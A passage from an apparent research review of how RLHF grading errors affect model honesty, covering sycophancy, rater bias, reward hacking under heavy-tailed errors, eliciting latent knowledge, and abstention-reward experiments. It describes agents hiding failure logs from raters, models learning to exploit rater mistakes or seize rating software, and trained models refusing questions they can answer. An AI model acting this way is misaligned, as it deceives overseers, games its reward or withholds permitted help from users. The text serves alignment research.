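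Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the shift depends on how often the model agrees with false claims before training. If it almost never does, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce, which limits the effect at moderate pressure. To see how often the condition for amplification holds, they took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

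They suggest that raters might reward agreement because it seems kinder or because the raters share the user's false belief. They derive a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when an answer endorses a false claim, just enough to keep training from increasing agreement. This requires a detector for such endorsements, and they acknowledge that any real detector would make mistakes, which training might then exploit.

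### Raters under strain

Bias can also come from the rater's psychological state rather than the content of the answer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) start from reports that people who label violent or abusive material work under sustained psychological strain. They propose that these raters may come to prefer answers that comfort and validate, and that RLHF could pass this preference on to models.

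In their model, a fraction f of comparisons comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, so the overall chance rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.12 between answers that should score equally. They use the same formula as Shapira and colleagues for the effect of training, and find that the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/κ), which is about 3.3 when κ is 0.1.

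The shift fδ remains even if the raters never influence one another and one rater's strain is unrelated to another's. Correlation between raters instead makes the shift hard to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. If each rater makes one comparison, the estimated preference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an audit would probably miss a shift of 3 points.

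All these parameters are illustrative. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from ranking ordinary answers. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The paper gives a reason to collect such data, but it is not evidence that strained raters shaped any released model. Its arithmetic applies to any condition that pushes many raters the same way, such as fatigue or a badly worded instruction.

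### Training selects for errors

The harmful errors discussed so far lean in one direction. Errors that average zero across all answers can also do harm, because a reward model makes the same error each time it scores a given answer, and training favours the answers that score highest.

If 100 answers are equally good and each score has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the errors average about zero. But the answer with the largest error scores highest, and its score is usually too high by around 2.5 standard deviations. With 1,000 answers, the excess is about 3.2.

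Selection still raises quality somewhat if the answers differ in quality. Suppose quality also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the error. The best-scoring of 100 answers then scores about 3.5 above average, half from quality and half from error. If the errors are three times as large as the differences in quality, the best-scoring answer scores about 7.9 above average, but only 0.8 of that is quality.

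This reassuring result depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has light tails if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution, and heavy tails if they become rare more slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how this distinction affects the KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

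With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a model must move a KL divergence of at least 12.5 from its starting behaviour to gain 5 points purely from errors. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A model that learns to produce such answers once in 200 gains at least 5 points on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.04. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 20,000 answers, it gains at least as much at a divergence of about 0.0006, so the KL penalty is very small. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors there are always policies with a tiny KL divergence, a reward as high as one likes and no more real value than the original model.

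They also prove a more optimistic result. If error and true quality both have light tails, error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They warn that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. It clearly fails in the Sydney example, where the error favours agreeing with a false claim.

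Capping the reward prevents enormous grading errors but not ordinary ones. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 can't overrate an answer by more than 1 point, but a model that finds a reliable way to get wrong answers accepted still earns the maximum every time. Theory shows that training would favor such answers if it found them. The next section covers the dispute over whether it would find them and how much that matters for honesty.

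### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful, unbiased and independent raters can still reward the wrong behaviour if they don't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while raters see only a log. If the installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can add an instruction that suppresses it. If the log is empty, raters can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

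For example, suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. If half of all attempts fail, an agent that leaves error messages visible is worth 0.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0. Suppose also that raters who see an empty log think there is a 10% chance that it conceals a failure and a 90% chance that the agent attempted nothing. They value the empty log at −0.6, compared with −5 for a visible failure, so the agent that hides its failures appears to be worth 2.7. Hiding failures would appear worse than leaving them visible only if raters put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

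Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF in this setting favours whatever behaviour looks best given the raters' beliefs. Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the rater. If the favoured behaviour is not actually the best, the model must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it makes raters overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. In "overjustification", it gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its performance. For example, an agent might print a long log that nobody wants because suspicious raters would otherwise assume it had skipped the job.

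If raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, they would allow for hidden failures and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. A more practical step is to model what the raters believe and use that model when learning the reward. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

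Even a perfect model of the raters may not be enough to determine the right reward. If raters see only a log, and a successful installation looks the same in it whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, we can learn only the average value of the two cases from their comparisons. A reward that strongly favours suppression can then fit the data as well as the correct one. More comparisons of the same logs can't distinguish the two rewards, but letting raters see the commands the agent ran would.

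### When more grades help

If a developer collects another 100,000 grades by asking more people from the same pool about the same answers, the raters' independent errors average out, but the errors they share mostly remain. The correlation between raters' errors therefore limits how many independent raters a panel can be worth. Once a panel is close to that limit, the money is better spent on raters with different sources of information.

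To find an error that consistently leans in one direction, the developer needs a more reliable measure than the ordinary grade. The grader with α = 0.05 and β = 0.3 accepts 62.5% of answers when only half are right. Experts who carefully checked 400 of those answers would measure the true share to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to expose the problem. Even a million more grades from the original grader would not expose it. The checks need to cover the kinds of answer on which the grader is likely to err, since an average over all answers can hide a large bias on a few. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses feedback that is biased on only some prompts, and shows that the amount of data needed depends on how common those prompts are and how strong the bias is. If the developer has a way to identify those prompts, they can concentrate questions on them.

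Whether a grader counts as biased also depends on the standard it is compared with. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI grader as biased when its preferences differ from those of human evaluators. A grader that shared every human misconception would be unbiased under this definition, so for honest answers the standard has to be the facts wherever someone can establish them.

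Labels also go out of date as training changes the model. A reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons of ordinary answers may have seen no invented citations, in which case its scores for them are unreliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists repeated data collection among the remedies when training leads a model to produce unusual outputs. The developer samples answers from the current model, has raters compare them, updates the reward model and continues training. The new comparisons teach the reward model to score invented citations lower if raters open the cited sources, but they raise the reward for inventing citations if raters don't check and are impressed.

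## Arguments: would training find honesty or a model of the rater?

More data does not remove systematic grading errors, but these errors damage honesty only if training leads the model to exploit them. Suppose a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, while its raters think it is Sydney but know most other capitals. The model could learn to say what it believes or what the raters will accept. These two policies produce the same answers and earn the same reward wherever the raters are right and the model knows the answer.

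Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, writes in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that many optimists expect capable enough models to end up honestly reporting their beliefs. He has mostly avoided simple training on human answers because he fears the model would learn to model the rater instead. The main arguments on both sides date from 2021 to 2024 and rely heavily on thought experiments, so a lot depends on which of their premises can be tested.

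### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show, given its current view and a planned sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond looks safe. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and under one of them a thief might swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the swap somewhere.

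To get at that information, the developer adds a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on these cases. The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location inside the predictor and puts it into words. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. When a thief has swapped the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

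Christiano and colleagues note that if the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator has the advantage, because it copies the mistake. This holds only for mistakes that follow a pattern, since the simulator can't copy a careless click that nobody could have predicted.

Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and a trusted operator exploits one of them and then labels the case as tampering. An onlooker who didn't think of that flaw would see no tampering, so a reporter that simulates the onlooker gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks for all hundred flaws would also match the label. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person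 understands. Its answers would differ little from the direct translator's on questions that some expert can settle, but could differ a great deal where no expert can check the answer.

These examples are meant to show how training methods could fail, not to estimate how often they do. Christiano and colleagues have one person propose a method and another look for any possible world, however unlikely, in which it fails. They are "tentatively optimistic" that some method will pass this test. A method that doesn't pass might still work on every model anyone builds.

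### Which policy is simpler

When two functions fit the training data equally well, the learning algorithm's tendencies determine which one it finds. People often expect it to find the simpler one. But "simpler" can mean that a function takes less information to write down or that it takes fewer steps to run, and a function can be simpler in one sense without being simpler in the other.

At first, honesty looks simpler on both measures. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator only has to read the answer from the right place in the predictor. In one of Christiano and colleagues' illustrations, the translator determines whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether two of the predictor's variables are equal. It can also reuse the predictor's computation, whereas the simulator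 has to infer from the video what a human would conclude.

The translator gets longer as the model's concepts move away from ours, but the simulator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as one that "moves diagonally at speed 1". To translate, the reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so doubling the number of cells doubles what it has to store. To simulate a human, it must store only how the objects behave, a description that grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be both shorter and faster than the translator.

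The simulator may not have to be learned from scratch, either. A predictor trained on a world full of people needs a good model of them anyway, and the reporter could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because they think a simulator learned from scratch is harder to rule out. For language models, which learn from text that people wrote, reuse seems the more realistic worry.

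Christiano had drawn a related distinction in a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, between reasoning about a human and reasoning as the human does. A system trained to label videos could learn to predict which label a person would assign, or to connect descriptions with videos in roughly the way a human brain does. Given a video of the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", a system that reasons about the person might answer "apple", because the person might take the money, while a system that reasons as the person does would see some text and no apple. Christiano expected a search for short programs to favour predicting the person, and a search for small circuits to favour reasoning as the person does. One plausible reason is that a short program can run for any number of steps, while a circuit needs extra parts for each extra step. Neural networks have a limited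 number of steps per word but can write out long chains of reasoning, so it isn't obvious which search their training resembles more.

A developer could try to favour honesty by penalising the reporter for whatever makes it a simulator. One idea is to penalise it for using results that the predictor computes late, since the predictor must work out where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to steal it. A simulator can therefore answer "safe" using earlier results than an honest reporter needs, so the penalty favours the simulator.

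In early 2022 the three researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for other ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families among 197 proposals and gives a counterexample for each. Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers change when hidden events change, even though the video stays the same. The human simulator could pass this test by using the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the hidden events without describing them. The Center's reviewers note that this trick is less demanding than honesty when simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. Their replies to several other proposals depend on the same condition.

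The argument from simplicity therefore depends on whether answering honestly or modeling the rater is simpler for a trained network, which is an empirical question. One test is to train reporters only on cases that people understand, then question them on cases where people are fooled. If they gave true answers, and did so more reliably as models grew, the pessimistic premise would look weak. If they instead became better at repeating what a fooled person would say, the optimistic premise would look weak.

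Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about penalizing a reporter for the computation it uses and checking that its answers are consistent across many inputs. A dishonest reporter might have to consider every other question that could expose it, while an honest one only has to answer the question asked. Rewards for admitting faults rest on a similar hope, that confessing is the easiest course. Christiano and colleagues also say their approach could fail by producing a reporter that works to appear consistent.

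### The best predictor of ratings

In item 20 of his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream AI development, argues that a model of the rater would fit the ratings better than honesty would. His argument therefore doesn't depend on which policy is simpler. Raters, he says, make mistakes that are regular, predictable and easy to describe. Whatever predicts their ratings best will also predict these mistakes, and will correctly expect higher scores for answers that trigger them. He calls this a fact about the environment rather than about any particular learning algorithm, and he concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

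Suppose raters grade 10,000 answers and get 2% of them wrong. A description of the grades that uses only the truth has to list the 200 mistakes as exceptions, which takes about 1,400 bits. A rule that predicts the mistakes, such as "people take the most famous city for the capital", replaces the list, and it shortens the description if it takes fewer than 1,400 bits to state. With 100,000 grades and the same error rate, that limit rises to about 14,000 bits. More data therefore strengthens the case for modelling the raters if their mistakes follow a rule. Random mistakes still have to be listed, however many grades there are.

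This calculation describes an ideal learner that looks for the shortest description, which real training doesn't do directly. Yudkowsky's conclusion also assumes perfect learning and perfect maximising, as John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who largely agrees with him, points out in Tyre and Wentworth's *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Wentworth says that item 20 alone is compatible with a world in which you train an AI on labelled examples of happy people, ask it for more, and it works. Item 20 therefore leaves open whether a trained model ends up pursuing the labels.

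Two of the premises can therefore be tested. The first is that raters' mistakes are regular enough to learn. Human raters and AI judges make correlated errors, which supports this premise but doesn't show how much of the error a model could predict. If strong models were given plenty of graded examples and still predicted poorly which new answers raters would misjudge, that would count against Yudkowsky. The second premise is that a model that can predict the mistakes will act on them. Developers could find this false even if the errors were perfectly regular, because a model can understand a misconception without repeating it.

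### An approximation that is right everywhere

Eli Tyre opened the dialogue with Wentworth by asking why any of this should be catastrophic, since a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should cause only a small loss of value in the places where it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the word "bias" misleads people because it suggests data that is nearly right. He said an approximate reward can be harmless, but it has to be approximately right everywhere, and human ratings are very far off in many situations.

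Suppose a grader's score is never more than 0.05 away from an answer's true value. Then the top-scoring answer can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, however hard training searches. Now suppose another grader scores 999 of 1,000 answers perfectly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is worthless. If values run from 0 to 1, this grader's average error can be as small as about 0.001, but a thorough search will pick the worthless answer.

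Tyre wasn't sure that small mismatches are so harmless. At 20, Tyre tried to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted to lighter books. Page count seems like an ordinary imperfect measure that failed in an everyday situation. One could answer that page counts are badly wrong about exactly the books that are quickest to read, so the example fits Wentworth's rule after all.

Wentworth's evidence that ratings go far wrong comes mostly from research on happiness, some of it recalled from memory. At a theme park, for example, queues might take up 95% of the time but only 30% of what a visitor remembers. This is a fair reason to distrust ratings of how pleasant something was, but it is weak evidence about ratings of factual answers. For the premise to hold there, most raters would have to be wrong about whole subjects, or reliably misjudge whole styles of answer. Researchers could look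 for such errors by having experts check grades subject by subject. If even the worst subjects showed only small errors, the argument would be much weaker when applied to honesty.

Wentworth expects the model to form a concept of what people want and another of the process that produces ratings. In his account, whenever the two differ during training, pursuing high ratings gets more reward, so training strengthens that aim. After training, the model may have new ways to pursue it, such as taking over the rating software and filling the database with approval.

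Tyre objected that raters would mark such behaviour down severely if they saw it in a simulated test. Wentworth thought this might not help, because a model that understood the test would see that real people were still grading it and would behave well to get good ratings. The same aim would lead it to control the real raters once it could, even without a long-term plan to deceive them.

Tyre's more interesting doubt is about the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, it can learn simple lessons before it has a clear idea of how ratings come about. From penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people, it might learn that violating people's bodies is bad, and never learn that only the raters' disapproval matters. Similarly, a model that learns not to invent citations or agree that Sydney is Australia's capital might generalise to "don't say what you think is false" before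 it can tell which falsehoods the raters miss.

Wentworth thought such early habits would matter less in more general intelligences, which work more by modelling the world and searching for plans. Tyre pointed to GPT-4, which seemed fairly general but which Tyre guessed was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Neither had evidence about its internals. A developer could gather evidence by testing copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Tyre's guess would gain support if the model stayed honest on questions that fool the raters even after it had become good at predicting the raters, while Wentworth's view would gain support if the model's honesty faded as its predictions improved.

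Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth replied that it roughly would, but that the model could still end up aiming for good ratings rather than the good outcomes they stand for, since nothing in training would distinguish the two. Training would, however, no longer favour aiming for ratings.

### Noisy labels, pretraining and the KL penalty

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents the dispute as a short play with two characters, the hopeful Simplicia and the despairing Doomimir. Doomimir claims that raters' mistakes push training towards "playing the training game", or modelling the process that assigns rewards. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with experiments in which networks learned to read handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings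 wouldn't just make a model slightly worse. Doomimir is interrupted before he can present his evidence.

Simplicia's condition on the experiments, that the correct label must remain more common than any single wrong one, matters more than the number twenty. If the twenty noisy labels fall evenly on the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the correct digit has three once the clean label is added. That is only 14% of the labels, but more than any other digit has. A shared misconception breaks the condition, so the network would learn "Sydney" for the same reason that it reads the digits correctly. In the comments under the play, Wentworth offered Yudkowsky's item 20 as the standard reply to Simplicia. Davis admitted that he had left the question open partly because he still found item 20 unclear.

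Simplicia's better example is a video-game agent trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level during training, so the agent learned to run right even when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to teach the intended behaviour. By analogy, a small share of questions on which experts overrule a popular belief might be enough to teach a model that true answers earn the reward. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have identified that particular failure beforehand. This objection is reasonable, because developers must know where popular belief is wrong to write such questions. Whether the lesson generalizes also needs testing, since the example would be of little use if training on a few misconceptions made a model resist only those few.

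In the comments, Davis continued the argument as Simplicia, writing that a language model's abilities come mostly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of human text. On this view, reinforcement learning adjusts the model only a little, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the pretrained model. The model has already learned human concepts and ways of reasoning, so it has less need to work out how its raters think. Threatening or bribing them would be a large departure from its earlier behaviour.

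Wentworth replied as Doomimir, noting that he wouldn't necessarily say all of it himself. He argued that human text is also full of information about the mistakes people make. A model trained on it learns that people can be flattered, trust detailed citations and share certain false beliefs. Pretraining should therefore, if anything, make raters' mistakes easier to exploit. He added that he had heard from people who work with RLHF that larger models do exploit such mistakes more. Davis was right to ask for details, because an anecdote about unnamed models is weak evidence.

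The KL penalty protects against outlandish behaviour much better than against flattery, which is common in human writing. If a model would threaten a rater once in a million answers before training, making it do so 95% of the time takes a KL divergence of about 13 nats. If the same model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, raising that to 95% takes only about 0.5 nats. Another comment under the play makes a similar point even about threats and promises, which are not so rare in internet text. To support Simplicia here, an experiment would have to show that a penalty weak enough to let a model improve also prevents it from learning ordinary, believable falsehoods.

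Stopping training early is the other common safeguard. Davis cites a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which people rated models' summaries as better at first, then worse, as the KL penalty weakened. One commenter thought that developers could usually stop near the peak if they had similar tasks with reliable labels to guide them, but expected performance to level off because they would have to stop so soon. Wentworth objected that the experiment also used human judgments to measure quality, so it couldn't have revealed a falsehood that people generally believe. For the same reason, he doubted that developers would notice and fix such failures, as Simplicia hopes.

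### Does reward select the best scorer?

Much of the pessimistic case rests on the assumption that training will produce a model that exploits the grader if doing so would score higher. A participant in the discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* disputes this, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded answer rather than picking the highest-scoring of all possible models. On this view, a flawed grader doesn't rule out a direct translator. If honest reporting produced most of a model's rewarded answers, training could keep strengthening it even if another policy would have earned slightly more reward.

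This describes training more accurately than the idea of a perfect maximiser does, and it implies that the outcome depends on the model's starting habits, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy. A biased grader can strengthen a habit of agreeing with users even if the model has no concept of the rater. The more worrying possibility is that a model works out what its grader rewards and adjusts to it. Assessing that possibility requires direct evidence of reward-seeking in trained models.

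How far training goes probably matters too. One commenter on the Tyre and Wentworth dialogue found the optimists' arguments sensible for a ChatGPT-like set-up, where a model first imitates human text and then gets RLHF on individual actions, but not for systems that learn in a more brain-like way or that gather and absorb new information themselves. If that is right, honesty in a lightly trained chatbot would be weak evidence about a model that has spent far longer in reinforcement learning and had more chances to learn what its grader overlooks.

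## Experiments: paying models to abstain or to state their confidence

Questions with stored answers work well for testing the scoring rules. They can't show whether a model would copy its raters' mistakes, because the grader makes few mistakes.

### Three-valued rewards

The simplest such reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it with GRPO to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. In one version of the test, the models also read retrieved documents.

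With those documents, Llama got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong before training, and abstained on 7.7%. After training, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. In a comparison run that scored abstentions as −1, the same as errors, the model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. Scoring abstentions differently from errors therefore lowered accuracy by about 4 points and removed about half of the errors.

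The improvement carried over to three question sets outside the training data. Averaged over all four sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. When Qwen answered without retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. By Chow's rule, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should make a model answer when it is more than 25%, 50% and 75% sure, respectively. Abstentions rose as predicted, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best setting, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what that setting trains for. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores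 higher, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, set the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty λ for errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about which of five to seven people always lie and which always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, errors dropped below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With λ = 10, abstentions on easy puzzles jumped to 97% after about 80 training steps, then fell to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

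Results were similar but less clear-cut for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but right answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error really deserves a ten-point penalty, but not if it deserves a two-point one.

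When the puzzle model trained with λ = 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking it again. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so on another attempt it could solve many of the puzzles it had first abstained on.

Stating the penalty in the prompt was not a substitute for training. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven frontier models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer and invited them to abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the stated penalty was 100 points. At that penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains averages −9.1 points per question, while abstaining every time would score zero. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to write the penalty into each question therefore depends on models having learned to respond to it.

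### When abstention takes over

A reward that makes abstention worthwhile can also teach a model to stop answering. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with the TruthRL reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of general factual questions. Llama's wrong answers on that set fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, but its right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 34.9%. On biomedical questions, which it had not trained on, its right answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. Qwen abstained on 83% of NaturalQuestions. With the smallest training batches tested, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning, because every abstention earned the same reward.

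Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which are common early in training. If a model writes seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. The update makes abstaining more likely, and the group contains no right answer to reinforce instead. If this happens on enough questions before the model has learned to answer them, the model ends up abstaining by default.

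*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of excessive refusal in a search agent, a model that looks things up over several steps before it answers. The agent received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for refusing, so by Chow's rule it should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%. It learned to refuse 99.9% of the time and got no questions right. When trained with no reward for refusing, the agent got 49.3% of questions right.

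The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain how such a small reward could have this effect. It divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so when a group has no right answers, a refusal worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth a full point. The agent's starting ability also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of successful searching, it refused only 23.9% of the time, even with a refusal reward of 0.2.

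### Why the KL penalty doesn't pull the model back

Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail to keep a model answering, even if the model used to answer nearly everything.

Let P be the chance that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(P/(1 − P)), which training adjusts. Let m be the average gain from answering instead of abstaining. With a KL penalty of strength κ and starting log-odds v₀, training pushes v by

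P(1 − P) × [m − κ(v − v₀)].

The reward contributes m, the KL penalty contributes the pull back towards v₀, and the factor in front multiplies both. That factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, about 0.01 when P is 1%, and about 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. A model that has almost stopped answering produces almost no answers to learn from, and the KL penalty averages over what the model now writes, so the answers that have disappeared barely affect it. The penalty for never answering is also small. For a model that used to answer 88% of questions, never answering gives a KL divergence of about 2.1, which means a penalty of 0.02 points when κ is 0.01.

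This would not stop a model from answering questions it knows if training could adjust v separately for each one. Che and colleagues show that v would then settle close to Chow's rule on each question. But questions share the network's parameters. Suppose λ is 4.5, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering is worth 0.45 on the easier half and −3.4 on the harder half, or about −1.5 on average. Lowering v on every question at once therefore raises the score at first, which lowers v on the easier questions too.

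The proof needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be an action the model samples during training, and the questions must share a decision signal with a limited range. Because the range is limited, the signal that marks a question as answerable can raise v only so far, and a large enough drop shared by all the questions outweighs it. Within the class of models Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

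A developer who watched only the average reward would see it improve steadily. In the example, it rises from about −1.5 to 0 as the model stops answering, although a model that answered only the easier half of the questions would average 0.225.

The condition on average score matches the cases where collapse has appeared so far. With a penalty of 1, Llama's answers at the start of training lose points on NaturalQuestions, where 55% are wrong and 39% right, but gain points on CRAG with retrieved documents. In the logic puzzles, a model that answers everything and gets about 16% wrong roughly breaks even at λ = 5, but averages about −0.8 at λ = 10 and −2.4 at λ = 20. Mohamadi and colleagues saw abstention take over at the latter two settings, temporarily in one and permanently in the other. This comparison is loose, because a model early in training gets more than 16% wrong.

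GRPO causes a different distortion once answers have become rare. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half, as if the penalty were 1. At λ = 4.5, the threshold should be 0.82, but GRPO trains the model to give answers it is 60% sure of, although these lose 1.2 points on average under the designed rule. Che and colleagues confirmed this in a small test that trained only the decision whether to answer, where penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect once answers were rare. Wei and colleagues had used a penalty of 1, which this distortion leaves unchanged.

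To test the collapse, Che and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions, in a mix where answering every question would lose points. To rule out GRPO's distortion as the cause, they used an algorithm that subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the spread of rewards. Each response had to begin with a word that meant either "answer" or "refuse".

On 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer, its median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right, so it was refusing questions it knew the answers to. In matching runs, they removed the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1.000, so its errors on hard questions had caused it to stop answering easy ones.

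The 7-billion-parameter model had only one training run. Its chance of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. The median then returned to 100%, though the mean reached only 65%. One run is not enough to establish how dependable the recovery is, and a developer would have had to keep training for thousands of steps while the model almost never answered to see it. Both models come from the same family, and a forced choice at the first word is simpler than an ordinary refusal, which can take many forms.

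### Rewards that adapt to what the model knows

Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the reward separately for each group of answers sampled for a question. If at least one answer in the group is right, they treat the question as one the model can answer, so right answers score 1 and both errors and abstentions score −1. If none is right, abstentions score 1 and errors −1. In a preliminary stage, half of the questions instead use right-or-wrong grading, which scores errors and abstentions the same, so the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers. When every question in this stage used right-or-wrong grading, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

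Llama ended with 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong on NaturalQuestions, both better than at the start. On the biomedical questions, its right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7% and its wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%. Gao and colleagues' method produced more right answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. On NaturalQuestions, it scores higher than the fixed reward if each error loses one point (26.0 to 23.4) but lower if each error loses two (9.3 to 11.9).

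The rule also treats a lucky guess as evidence that the model knows the answer. Suppose a model with a 10% chance of being right makes seven attempts at a question and abstains once. There is a 52% chance that at least one attempt is right, in which case the abstention earns −1, the same as an error. This encourages the model to answer more often than its chances of being right justify.

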